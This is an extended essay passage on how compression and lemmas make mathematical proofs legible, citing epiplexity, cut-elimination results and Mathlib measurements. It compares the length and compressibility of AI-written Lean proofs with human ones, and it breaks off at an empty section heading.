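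In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a time limit into the measure of information itself. They consider only prediction programs P that run within a time limit t, and choose the one that gives the smallest total of

$$\text{length}(P) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where X is the data and P(X) is the probability that the program gives to it. This is minimum description length with a clock. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with this much time can learn from it. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to such an observer.

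A pseudorandom generator shows how much a limit on computing time matters. It stretches a short secret key, say 100 bits, into a million bits that look random. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is little more than the combined length of the key and the generator's program. But if the generator is secure, an observer without the key can't predict the bits noticeably better than chance in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that for this observer, the output's time-bounded entropy (its unpredictable information) is close to a million bits, and its epiplexity (the structure the observer can learn) is close to zero.

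They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. They quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, because the rows contained patterns that took effort to find. All three rules are equally short, so description length alone can't distinguish them. A mathematician who can't follow a machine's proof faces a similar uncertainty, because more study might reveal a pattern, as with rule 54, or there might be none that a person could find.

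Order also matters when time is limited. In the ideal theory, two pieces of data contain the same total information whichever comes first, apart from a negligible term. But someone who reads the product of two large primes first may be unable to find the primes, even though multiplying them is easy. Finzi and colleagues found a milder effect with chess games. Models that saw the final position before the moves predicted the data less accurately than models that saw the moves first, but given enough computing power, they also learned more structure from it. Order presumably matters to readers of a proof in a similar way, even though a proof that opens with its main idea has nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity as one that leaves the idea to page 190.

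However, epiplexity describes a source of data, usually a whole dataset, and researchers can only estimate it, for example from how much a model's loss falls during training. It is therefore not a ready-made score for proofs. We can still take from it the idea that information depends on the observer's time and on what the observer already has. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity that accounts for what the observer already has.

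### How much lemmas can shorten a proof

Proving an intermediate claim once and then reusing it can make a proof shorter and quicker to read. Suppose a set contains 0, and whenever it contains a number x, it also contains x + 1. The direct proof that it contains 1,024 uses this rule 1,024 times.

We call n a safe jump if adding it to any member of the set gives another member. The rule makes 1 a safe jump. We can prove a lemma that if n is a safe jump, so is 2n, because we can add n twice. Using the lemma ten times shows that 1,024 is a safe jump, so the set contains 0 + 1,024. This proof takes about a dozen steps instead of 1,024.

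We can apply the same trick to the doubling. Call n a safe number of doublings if doubling any safe jump n times gives another safe jump. The first lemma shows that 1 is a safe number of doublings. The second lemma is that if n is a safe number of doublings, so is 2n, because we can do the n doublings twice. Using the second lemma ten times shows that 1,024 is a safe number of doublings, so 2^1024 is a safe jump. In about two dozen steps, we have proved that the set contains a particular 309-digit number. Each further layer of lemmas adds another exponential.

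This saving requires lemmas. A direct proof for 1,024 must use the step from 500 to 501. Otherwise, every step in the proof would also be true of the set that contains only the numbers from 0 to 500, and the proof would wrongly show that this set contains 1,024. Pudlak uses this argument to build a series of theorems whose proofs stay fairly short while their shortest cut-free proofs, which use no intermediate claims, grow extremely fast.

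Eliminating every cut, as Gentzen's theorem allows, can therefore make a proof enormously longer. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed around 1980 that no fixed number of stacked exponentials can bound this growth. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives an example with a proof of at most 253 lines. Resolution, which many automatic provers use and which works without such lemmas, needs at least 10^19200 clauses to prove the same thing.

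In *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos (1984) presented an inference whose derivation fits on a few pages if one first proves a handful of lemmas. The lemmas are dispensable in principle, but according to Aryal's summary of the argument, any derivation without them, in a standard cut-free system, would be too long for anyone to write down.

Stronger assumptions can also shorten proofs. Kurt Gödel stated a theorem of this kind in the 1930s, and Pudlak gives a later version by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski that has a very short proof. If we add a new axiom A to a theory, then "A or B" has a trivial proof for any statement B, because A is an axiom. The old theory might also prove "A or B", but without that shortcut. If a computable function limited how much longer the old proof could be, we could search up to that limit and so decide whether B follows from the old theory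 plus "not A". For most theories of interest that problem is undecidable, so no such function exists.

New vocabulary alone can make proofs much shorter. One extension of standard set theory adds classes, which are collections too large to be sets. It proves the same theorems about sets, but Pudlak shows that some of them have far shorter proofs in the extension. New vocabulary matters more for AI mathematics than new axioms do, because AI systems that write in Lean generally use the same axioms as people but can define whatever concepts they need.

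All these examples are extreme, and logicians constructed most of them for the purpose. Pudlak notes that nobody can yet show that a famous theorem whose known proofs are all long, such as the four-color theorem, has no short proof. The results prove that naming intermediate claims can turn an impossibly long proof into a readable one, but how much it helps in ordinary mathematics has to be measured.

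### Legibility as a code length

We can now define legibility in the theory's own terms. Take a reader who knows certain things, which we call r, and has time t to spend. Let A be the complete argument, with every step small enough for this reader to accept on sight. A text x is legible to the reader if it meets two conditions:

- Its code length is small when r supplies the probabilities.
- The reader can reconstruct A from x and r within time t.

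Without the time condition, a theorem's statement would count as a perfectly legible proof, since the reader could in principle run the theorem pump. A paper in advanced geometry would be equally legible to an expert and a schoolchild if r were left out.

Code length and page count can differ. A thousand pages that repeat one calculation with different numbers can have a shorter code than ten pages of unfamiliar definitions, if the reader notices the pattern. Aryal's study of OpenAI's Lean library includes a crude measurement of code length, using as its reader a simple language model that had seen only Mathlib and predicted each token from the four before it. The model needed 5.15 bits per token for Mathlib text it hadn't seen, 6.67 for Lean code that people had written for research projects, and 7.00 for OpenAI's text. About three quarters of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib came from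 names, so the measurement mostly reflects unfamiliar vocabulary, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A human reader who knows more than Mathlib's naming habits could rank the texts differently.

The definition covers following an argument and gives some credit for reusable parts, but it leaves out seeing why the theorem is true.

### Too dense or too long

A text can fail either condition, so it can be illegible in two opposite ways. Both can happen even with a theorem as simple as the fact that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. Most readers would be happy with this proof. The expression equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6.

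A much denser proof is the single equation

$$n^3 - n = 6\binom{n+1}{3}$$

where the bracket stands for the number of ways to choose three things from n + 1 things. For positive n, this is a complete proof for a reader who knows the formula for that number, because a number of ways is always whole. For anyone else, it is a riddle. The text has very few symbols but relies on an abstraction that the reader may lack, so the reader has to spend time rebuilding it or give up.

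We could also split the numbers into six cases, depending on the remainder when we divide n by 6. If n = 6k + 1, then n³ − n = 216k³ + 108k² + 12k, which is 6 times a whole number. If n = 6k + 2, then n³ − n = 216k³ + 216k² + 66k + 6, which is also 6 times a whole number. The other four cases work the same way, so the proof needs only school algebra but does the same calculation six times. A lemma would avoid this repetition by showing that adding 6 to n always changes n³ − n by a multiple of 6. It is then enough to try the numbers from 0 to 5, which give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. The repetition is only tedious with six cases, but if there were a million, no person could read the proof without the lemma.

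Naming a repeated part also adds steps, so it doesn't always shorten a proof. Under Aryal's rule, which counts the steps in a Lean proof term, naming a part that needs s steps to prove and appears u times shortens the proof when (u − 1) × s is greater than u + 1. A ten-step argument therefore only has to appear twice, while a two-step argument has to appear four times. Naming an argument that appears only once never shortens the proof, though an author may still name it to help the reader.

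Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a new abstraction shortens proofs but increases the number of options at every step. This can make the search for a proof shorter or longer. Suppose a prover has 10 possible moves at each step and needs 6 steps, which gives a million sequences to try. If new lemmas raise the number of moves to 20 and cut the proof to 4 steps, only 160,000 sequences remain. If they raise it to 100 instead, there are 100 million. A system that searches for proofs can therefore benefit from being selective about lemmas, and the ones it keeps may not suit a human reader.

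If a system compresses very well and writes for a reader like itself, its proofs should be too dense for people, because its shortest code would use all the abstractions it has learned. Its proofs may well be too long, however, if it gains nothing from shorter text and only needs a checker to accept the result. The compression theory on its own predicts dense proofs, so needless repetition would be evidence of too little compression. Tao complains of both failures in the same text, with trivial steps padded and novel ones rushed.

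A more pessimistic possibility is that AI provers are producing proofs that nobody can make much shorter. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, think this is plausible and cite the speed-up theorems in support. They suggest that long AI proofs differ from the long proofs of the past in their "apparent resistance to compression". People can summarize a long classical proof through its main lemmas, they argue, but AI proofs often have little discernible structure.

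The speed-up theorems give this guess little support. They show that some statements have no short proof in a given system, but not that the theorems AI systems prove are among them. A theorem with a rambling machine proof may also have a short, clear one. Formal proofs can also be extremely long without an AI author. Yu and Jia's own example is the formal verification of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The original argument takes a few hundred pages, the formal version has about half a million lines of code, and checking it takes hundreds of millions of basic steps. At Yu and Jia's rate of 1,000 steps an hour, reading 300 million steps would take about 150 years of full-time work. But people can read the few hundred pages, which serve as a short code for readers who know the mathematics. Yu and Jia's guess is still worth keeping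 as a rival prediction, because anyone can test it by trying to shorten a machine's proof.

### Why a pure compressor should write like a person

The compression account also predicts that a system that has learned only to compress human writing should write like humans, including in how it organizes a proof.

Suppose that at a certain point in an argument, human authors state a lemma 80% of the time and write out the steps in full 20% of the time. A model that gives these choices probabilities of 80% and 20% needs an average of 0.72 bits to encode which one occurred, while a model that gives each 50% needs 1 bit. Any split other than 80/20 takes more than 0.72 bits, so training to reduce code length pushes the model toward the human frequencies. If the model then writes by drawing each choice with the probability it gives it, it will state a lemma about 80% of the time.

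Finzi and colleagues agree that no model can predict data better on average than the process that produced it, but they add that a model with limited time may need concepts that the process never used. Their example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch cells on a grid on and off. A model with unlimited time could just apply the rules, but one with limited time does better to learn about the shapes that drift across the grid and how they collide. Similarly, a model of human mathematics might contain concepts that no mathematician has, but as long as its only goal is to predict human text, it would use them to produce text like ours.

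Real models can fall short of this. Their predictions are imperfect, and small errors may add up over a long text. There are also few human proofs with a million lines, so a model writing one has little to imitate. Even so, the compression account gives no reason to expect a model that has only learned to predict human proofs to tend to write them in a strange form. If machine proofs are systematically unlike human ones, most of the difference should come from what happens after pretraining or from how people use the model.

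Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause of hard-to-read proofs. If a proof's score depends only on whether Lean accepts it, a correct proof earns the same reward whether it is clear or confusing. Search can also change the form of proofs, even without further training. Suppose a model writes compact proofs 90% of the time and long case-by-case proofs 10% of the time, and that on some hard problem the compact attempts succeed once in 1,000 tries and the long ones once in 20. If we run the model many times and keep only the proofs that pass the checker, about 85% of them will be long, even though most of the model's attempts are compact.

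Better compression should arguably still lead to legibility eventually. A model that predicts human text very well has to track what mathematicians know and what would confuse them, because those things affect what they write next, so it would have much of the knowledge it needs to write for them. But training that rewards correct proofs may do little to make the model use that knowledge. The theory predicts at most that, if compression is enough by itself, legibility should improve as models become more capable, even if nobody trains them for it.

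The table lists the predictions that evidence could settle. Those about length, resistance to compression and density are competing explanations of why any one passage is hard to understand, though different parts of a proof could be hard for different reasons.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only to predict human mathematics writes proofs with a human form. | Its proofs, with no selection, are organized like human ones. | Its proofs already differ from human ones as much as those of fully trained systems. |
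| Rewarding or selecting proofs only for correctness moves them away from the human form. | The difference grows with this training or with more search. | The form stays the same. |
| Machine proofs are too long because they name too few reusable parts. | They use less of the shortening available from lemmas than human proofs do. | They contain little repetition, or human proofs waste just as much. |
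| Machine proofs resist compression. | Neither people nor programs can shorten them much. | Someone makes a long one far shorter. |
| Machine proofs are too dense. | They use abstractions that readers lack, and explaining these makes the proofs readable. | Their concepts are familiar, or explaining the new ones doesn't help. |
| Better compression brings legibility by itself. | More capable models write more clearly without training for it. | Clarity stays flat or declines as capability grows. |

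## Is human mathematics the part of mathematics that compresses well?

A computer can derive endless true statements from any set of axioms, but almost all of them are useless. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of what can be derived, distinguished by how much shorter it gets when definitions, lemmas and theorems build on one another. If they are right, a machine's proof might be hard to read because it belongs to a part of mathematics that can't be shortened this way, in which case rewriting it would not help.

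### How much names can save

Writing a million takes a million tally strokes but only seven digits in base 10. Base 10 is shorter because it names repeated parts, with 10 standing for ten strokes, 100 for ten tens, and so on. Aksenov and colleagues call such a name a macro. In their model only the number of symbols matters, so 347 takes 14 symbols, for three hundreds, four tens and seven ones. The number below a million that needs the most symbols is 999,999, which takes 54. Adding one more macro extends the range to every number below ten million and requires at most nine more symbols, so the range grows exponentially while the maximum number of symbols grows linearly.

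The saving depends on how many macros there are and how they are spaced:

| Macros | Number of macros below a million | Symbols needed for the most expensive number below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 999,999 |
| 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 | 5 | 289 |
| Powers of ten | 5 | 54 |
| Squares | 998 | 4 |

The squares do so well because every whole number is the sum of at most four of them, but using them means remembering 998 names. The powers of ten save nearly as much and take far less memory. Aksenov and colleagues think human mathematics strikes a similar balance.

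Numbers are an easy case because only the count of strokes matters. In a formal proof the order of the symbols matters too, and macros can help far less. For example, if order didn't matter, a string of 1,000 letters, each an a or a b, would be determined by its number of a's. Four macros, for ten and a hundred of each letter, would shorten any such string to 28 symbols or fewer. If order does matter, there are 2^1000 different strings. With 1,000 macros, each symbol is a choice among about 2^10 options, so some strings still need about 100 symbols. A million macros only reduce this to about 50.

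The paper proves a general version of this contrast. When order matters, nearly all strings shrink by at most a constant factor, even if the number of macros of each length grows as any fixed power of that length. A macro for a long stretch of letters helps only if that exact stretch appears, and the number of possible stretches doubles with each added letter. The paper also constructs a set of macros that gives larger gains, but that set needs macros for roughly one in seven strings of 1,000 letters, which is more than 10^300 macros for that length alone. Language models helped with the proofs, and an AI prover called Aleph verified the theorems in Lean.

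The contrast depends on how fast the number of different strings grows with length, and order is only a convenient way to describe it. In some systems order matters, but this number grows slowly enough for a few macros to give exponential gains. So the claim about human mathematics is that it grows slowly with length, inside a space of valid deductions that grows exponentially.

To show that the rest of this space resists compression, Aksenov and colleagues consider long formulas, built from "and", "or" and "not", that are false whatever truth values their variables take. The theorem that such a formula is always false is easy to state, but they argue that for a typical formula, no system of definitions could radically shorten the proof. Their argument depends on standard but unproved assumptions in complexity theory, related to the P versus NP problem.

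Shortening a text by naming its repeated patterns is a much narrower idea than Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can print the digits of pi, but nobody knows of a repeated pattern in them worth naming. Naming is a better model of reading, because a reader can look up a defined word and carry on without running a long computation.

### The test on Mathlib

The team tested the model on Mathlib as it stood in October 2025, when it had about 464,000 theorems, definitions and other elements. They measured three properties of each element:

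- Its wrapped length is the number of tokens in its Lean source.
- Its unwrapped length is the number of primitive terms that remain after replacing every reference with what it stands for, over and over, down to Lean's core library.
- Its depth is the length of the longest chain of references from the element down to that core.

If an element u refers w₁ times to v₁, w₂ times to v₂, and so on, its unwrapped length is

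$$|u| = \sum_i w_i\,|v_i|$$

The paper's example is a lemma stating that B follows from "A and B". Its statement and proof together refer four times to Lean's basic notion of a type, twice to "and", and once to the rule that extracts the right-hand half, so its unwrapped length is 7. Using this lemma ten times would add 70 terms to a theorem's unwrapped length, and using that theorem ten times in another would add at least 700.

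Median wrapped length stayed between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at depths from 0 to about 300, apart from some outliers at the deepest levels, while median unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level. The longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10^104 primitive terms, but Barkeshli and colleagues report that its Lean text takes about 600 lines.

This is roughly what the place-notation model predicts, and it doesn't fit either of the models in which order matters. With a modest number of macros, those models predict that macros almost never contain other macros, so depth would hardly exceed one. With an enormous number, they predict that wrapped length grows as the square of depth, but in Mathlib it barely changes with depth.

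The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose. It does not identify which elements of Mathlib correspond to the macros, and calls doing so a deep open problem. Its data also record only how often one element refers to another, so two proofs that use the same lemmas in different orders look identical.

Even the rate of one bit per level depends on how researchers build the graph of references. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of only 84 for the graph of declarations in a February 2026 version. If the 10^104 terms, or about 345 bits, had accumulated over 84 levels, the growth would still be exponential, but the rate would be about four bits per level.

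A bigger problem is that a worthless library could show the same patterns. Suppose a library starts with any true statement T, its next theorem is "T and T", and each later theorem joins two copies of the one before. Each theorem has a short proof that cites the previous one twice, so wrapped length stays flat while unwrapped length doubles at every level. After 300 levels, unwrapped length passes 10^90. Barkeshli and colleagues use a similar series of "and" statements to illustrate how quickly pointless truths multiply. So compressibility may be necessary for mathematics that people value, but it can't be sufficient.

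The figure of 10^104 is the length of one particular proof with a fresh copy of each lemma at every use, and there could be a much shorter proof that uses no lemmas. The test does show that Mathlib's authors rely extremely heavily on nested names, and that nobody could read or write these proofs with every name expanded.

### How much is due to Mathlib's editors?

Mathlib's reviewers ask contributors for much of what the test found. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib's values*, they often want a theorem broken into many small lemmas, far more than papers usually do, and definitions that apply as widely as possible. Reviewers who follow the Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* also check whether a more general form of a result already exists, and whether a different structure would greatly simplify a proof. They would probably ask the author of a 2,000-token proof to split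 it. The flat wrapped length is therefore partly a result of editorial policy. Aksenov and colleagues grant that contributors' choices shape Mathlib's structure, and say that the flat curve isn't surprising.

The editors want code that other people can reuse and maintain, and small general lemmas serve that purpose. The Lean community says that a lower line count can be a side effect of a better proof but "is not a goal". According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, AI-written code missed the editors' standard "by a large margin" as of March 2026.

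Editing can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer can ask for a shared lemma only where several arguments have something in common, so review couldn't shorten a proof that consists of a million unrelated cases this way. But authors can also leave proofs longer than they need to be. Aryal found that Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening available from naming repeated steps, while OpenAI's achieve 31%. A measurement of Mathlib alone therefore mixes the compressibility of the mathematics with the work people put into compressing it. To separate the two, researchers could measure the same theorems before and after review.

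### Compression as a measure of interest

An AI system that explores mathematics on its own needs some way to decide which theorems are worth keeping. Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores for this:

$$T_0 = \frac{\text{unwrapped length}}{\text{wrapped length}} \qquad\qquad I_0 = \frac{\text{wrapped length of the proof}}{\text{wrapped length of the statement}}$$

T₀ is high where definitions save a lot of length, and the paper suggests that an agent could track the average T₀ to stay near human mathematics. I₀ is high for a theorem with a short statement and a long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem would presumably have a very high I₀, because a schoolchild can understand the statement but the proof takes a vast amount of machinery.

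Neither score is reliable for a single theorem. Mathlib contains a trivial lemma stating that zero is infinitesimal, which has a wrapped length of 8 and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10^31. Its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10^30 only because it mentions concepts that are built on many other definitions.

The paper describes a flaw in I₀. An example is the theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement is short even when k is 10^100. But Pudlak proved in the 1980s that the system's own proofs of such a theorem need at least on the order of √k symbols, here 10^50, whatever definitions they use. Since k can be as large as we like, so can I₀, yet few mathematicians would care about any one of these theorems.

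The proposed remedy resembles PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A random walker moves through the library, usually from a theorem to something its proof refers to, and sometimes jumps to an element chosen according to a blend of T₀ and I₀. An element ranks highly if the walker visits it often, so a result ranks higher when the proofs of other high-ranking results refer to it. The ranking therefore reflects usefulness, which the simple ratios ignore. However, if the blend gives one logical curiosity an extremely high score, the walker will keep jumping to it, so the remedy works only if extreme scores are reduced first. The paper proposes putting T₀ and I₀ on comparable scales and says the method will probably need tuning. It doesn't test the method against mathematicians' judgments.

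The number of references to a result is also a poor guide to its importance. Li and colleagues found that Lean inserts 74.2% of the references in Mathlib automatically. The rule that everything equals itself is the second most referenced item, with 69,580 references, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem isn't in the top 100.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, doubts that any single quantity can measure how interesting a theorem is. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, while a routine calculation may have a short statement and a long proof. To test possible measures, Gangloff looked at which Mathlib theorems people had singled out, by listing them among the main results of a file, putting them on one of four curated lists, or giving them a name such as "Fermat's little theorem". The table shows how often each measure ranks a singled-out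 theorem higher than one from the same subfield that wasn't singled out. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking by | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth of the chain of dependencies | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once there is a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
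| Those features plus a language model's rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The measure in the top row is close to I₀, and depth is closely tied to unwrapped length. Both do clearly better than chance, which gives the compression view some support, but a combination of features does better. Gangloff also found that long proofs of short statements, and proofs that rest on long chains of earlier results, are more likely to appear on curated lists in two other formal libraries, Metamath's and HOL Light's. Different communities wrote these libraries, so the preference isn't just a product of Mathlib's review rules.

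The features were much worse at distinguishing a theorem from close variants of it. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants of 1,500 theorems, and another model proved many of them. Without clues from the surrounding file, the features identified the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. Even this advantage seemed to come from patterns in how the model wrote the variants. These measures of length and structure capture little of what leads mathematicians to prefer one version of a theorem.

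How much other results used a definition predicted whether people had singled it out (0.677) better than the definition's own form did (0.609). For theorems, later use added nothing to the other features. The result for definitions fits the compression view fairly well, since a macro is valuable only if it shortens other things. It also means an agent that has just invented a concept can't tell from the definition alone whether it will be useful.

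### Do faster agents need compression too?

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that AI agents, like people, will have to stay in the compressible part of mathematics. They write that even agents "perhaps a billion times faster than us" could do no more than we can with a proof a googol (10^100) steps long. Michael Freedman co-wrote both this essay and *Compression Is All You Need*, so they aren't independent endorsements of the idea.

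The argument is sound for proofs of that length. Yu and Jia assume that a person reads 1,000 steps an hour. An agent a billion times faster would read a trillion steps an hour, or nearly 10^16 a year, and would still need about 10^88 years to read 10^104 steps.

The argument fails for proofs as long as those AI actually produces. If we count each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as one step, a person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them, while the agent would need less than a tenth of a second. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that the comfortable scale for an AI system and for a person may differ by a factor of a million. They call this small next to the combinatorial explosion of formal mathematics, and it is, but it is enough to make a proof too long for any person to read.

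Compression might matter more for finding proofs than for reading them, because finding them is harder. In the essay's rough model, the time to find a proof grows exponentially with its length. A billion-fold increase in speed would add only about 30 steps to the longest proof an agent could find if each extra step doubled the search time, or about 2,100 if each step added 1%. Greater speed alone therefore doesn't help much, and the authors conclude that the main way past this limit is to use abstractions that make proofs shorter.

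But an agent can also avoid a long search by dividing the work. Suppose it splits a theorem into 10,000 intermediate claims and finds a 100-line proof of each. No single search is long, but the finished proof has a million lines. The agent needed the claims to find the proof, but it may have used each only once, in a form too specific for anyone else to use. So the difficulty of long searches gives an agent a reason to state intermediate claims, but not necessarily to make them general or keep the whole proof short.

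Even agents that look for good abstractions may choose ones that don't suit people. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a superhuman AI mathematician might be satisfied with a two-page explanation of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent that kept to compressible mathematics could therefore still write proofs too dense for people to follow.

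## Are AI-written proofs less compressed than human ones?

AI-written proofs in Lean are longer than human ones and leave more of their repeated steps unnamed. But naming every exact repetition would make OpenAI's proofs only about 10% shorter on average, so most of their extra length must come from something else.

### When does a name shorten a proof?

Suppose a proof needs the same 20-step argument five times. Writing it out each time takes 100 steps. Proving it once as a named claim takes 20 steps for the argument, one to introduce the name and five to use it, or 26 in total. If the proof needs the argument only once, writing it in place takes 20 steps and naming it takes 22. Aryal's general rule is that naming an s-step argument used u times saves space when (u − 1) × s is greater than u + 1.

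Aryal uses this rule to work out how much an author could have shortened a proof. For example, a proof might have 40 steps of its own and use two different 20-step arguments five times each. It has 240 steps if the author names neither argument, 166 if the author names one, and 92 if the author names both. Aryal measures the savings in bits, where one bit means halving the length. Naming one argument saves log₂(240/166), or 0.53 bits, and naming both saves log₂(240/92), or 1.38 bits. If the author named only one, the realized compression is 0.53/1.38, or 38%.

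For a whole collection of proofs, Aryal adds up the bits before dividing:

$$\text{realized compression} = \frac{\sum \log_2 (S/A)}{\sum \log_2 (S/G)}$$

S is a proof's length when nothing is named. A is its length when only the author's space-saving names are kept, and G is its length after a program has named every repeated argument it finds worth naming. Useless names don't lower an author's score, because A leaves them out. Aryal counts that waste separately.

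This measure compares each proof with other versions of itself, so it doesn't require a human proof of the same theorem. That is useful because people and AI systems have mostly proved different theorems.

### Repetition inside individual proofs

Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen OpenAI projects and three smaller AI collections: a sphere-packing proof by Math Inc's Gauss, AxiomProver's solutions to problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, and solutions by Harmonic's Aristotle to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aryal compared them with Mathlib and with two human research projects, one on Carleson's theorem in analysis and one on turning a sphere inside out. People wrote these two projects to prove a particular result, as AI systems usually do, whereas Mathlib's contributors are building a library.

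The table covers proofs with at least ten steps, counted in the proof term rather than in the text the author typed. The last row, calculated from Aryal's averages, shows how much shorter the proofs would become if someone named every repeated argument worth naming and removed every name that wastes space.

| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
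| Proofs measured | 143,439 | 3,195 | 25,927 | 3,553 | 353 | 29 |
| Proofs that state an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% | 69% |
| Claims with more than one use | 25% | 22% | 16% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Proofs that are longer because of their claims | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% | 55% |
| Realized compression | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| Realized compression, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% | – | – |
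| Average shortening still possible | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 19% | 17% |

Automation accounts for part of the gap in realized compression. A tactic such as `omega` writes an argument into the proof term that is often very repetitive, and the author can't name any part of it. About 21% of OpenAI's proofs call such tactics, compared with 4% of Mathlib's. Among proofs that call none, OpenAI's realize 55% of the available compression and Mathlib's 86%, so the gap is smaller but still large. Human research code reaches 82% on such proofs, and Aryal found no clear difference between these projects and Mathlib.

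These figures are for whole collections, and individual projects overlap. If we look only at proofs without automation, a random OpenAI project has higher realized compression than a random Mathlib project 36% of the time. When Aryal grouped proofs by size, Mathlib did better in every group from 30 steps up, so the gap isn't just due to long proofs being harder to organize.

Claims stated within a proof make it longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of Mathlib's. This gap arises mainly because OpenAI's agents state such claims more often. Among proofs that state any, the shares are closer, at about 85% for OpenAI and about three quarters for Mathlib. A claim that lengthens a proof can still help a reader, as `hac` arguably does in the small proof about a ≤ c + 1. Most of Mathlib's claims are also used only once, and they organize its proofs without shortening them. OpenAI's most typical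 needless claim is less helpful, since it states an equation, proves it with `omega`, and uses it once.

The possible savings are small in every collection. Naming repeated arguments would shorten only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs and 0.1% of Mathlib's by half or more. Even if names took up no space, removing every repetition would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 20% on average. These figures count each proof equally, and a few long proofs contain far more repetition. One of the most repetitive is Mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8-by-8 table of numbers, has determinant 1. The author's version has 561,653 steps, as many as it would with nothing named. Naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052.

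### Repetition that the measure misses

Aryal's program treats two arguments as the same only if they are identical. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and apply it to different cases, but the program doesn't count this as reuse. It also can't detect when a proof lacks such a lemma. For example, the six-case proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 uses different numbers in each case, so the program would find almost no repeated argument to name.

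This could matter a lot for AI-written proofs. In a chat thread among Lean users (Buzzard, Myers and Broshi, 2026), Myers suspected that such proofs are ten times too long at several levels at once: each block of code is ten times as long as it should be, there are ten times as many lemmas as necessary, and larger pieces reappear in slightly different variants because the author didn't state them generally enough. If so, the factors multiply, and a proof with n levels would be 10^n times too long. That is only a guess, but Aryal's measure can't detect near-duplicates of this kind.

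Aryal also measured how much separate lemmas shorten a project. Copying each of a project's own lemmas into every place that cites it makes the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as long and the median part of Mathlib about 2.1 times as long, but the difference isn't statistically significant. In the first 67 OpenAI projects, lemmas had seemed to shorten the text more than in Mathlib, but that result disappeared when Aryal added the rest. These results therefore show no sign that OpenAI's agents make less use of separate lemmas than people do, and the shortfall Aryal found is inside individual proofs.

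### Main theorems that are twenty times as long

AI and human proofs of typical theorems differ modestly in length. In the median OpenAI project, a theorem takes 27 steps, compared with 18.5 in Mathlib and 29 in human research code. Aryal attributes most of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib to automation.

The gap between AI and human proofs is far larger for the theorems a project sets out to prove. A December 2026 paper compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, OpenAI's proofs were roughly twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length. They also had much more compression debt, which is high when an author spells out most of a proof in one place and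 puts little of it into named lemmas that other proofs can use.

These results are compatible with Aryal's. The OpenAI projects in that study average about 375 theorems each, and nearly all of these are presumably small steps toward a main result. So the typical theorem can be of ordinary length even if the main theorems have enormous proofs.

It is less clear how much of the factor of twenty is avoidable, because two statements of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's agents worked on open problems, and some famous open problems take one line to state but may need a very long proof from anyone. The human-led projects are a better comparison than all of Mathlib, because people also organized them around particular results, but those results may still have been easier to prove. Some of the 192 may not be main theorems, since Xena pointed out that some of OpenAI's Lean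 code never states the paper's main result. But that would probably make the AI proofs look shorter, since an intermediate result is usually easier to prove.

The paper also found that people and AI agents were both less likely to build on a theorem if its proof had a high compression debt. Among theorems of a given length, people and agents built on ones with the same debt. Barlark reports the paper's conclusion that there is a gap between how AI uses cumulative knowledge and how it contributes to it. The agents rely on mathematics that others have divided into convenient pieces, but divide their own less well.

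However, this may not mean that either group prefers well-organized proofs, since authors can use a theorem without reading its proof. Basic facts tend to have short proofs and many uses, while a project's final result tends to have a long proof and no uses. That would produce the same association even if no author cared about compression. The agreement between people and agents is also less surprising if both mostly build on the same basic facts in Mathlib.

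### How much do AI libraries reuse their own results?

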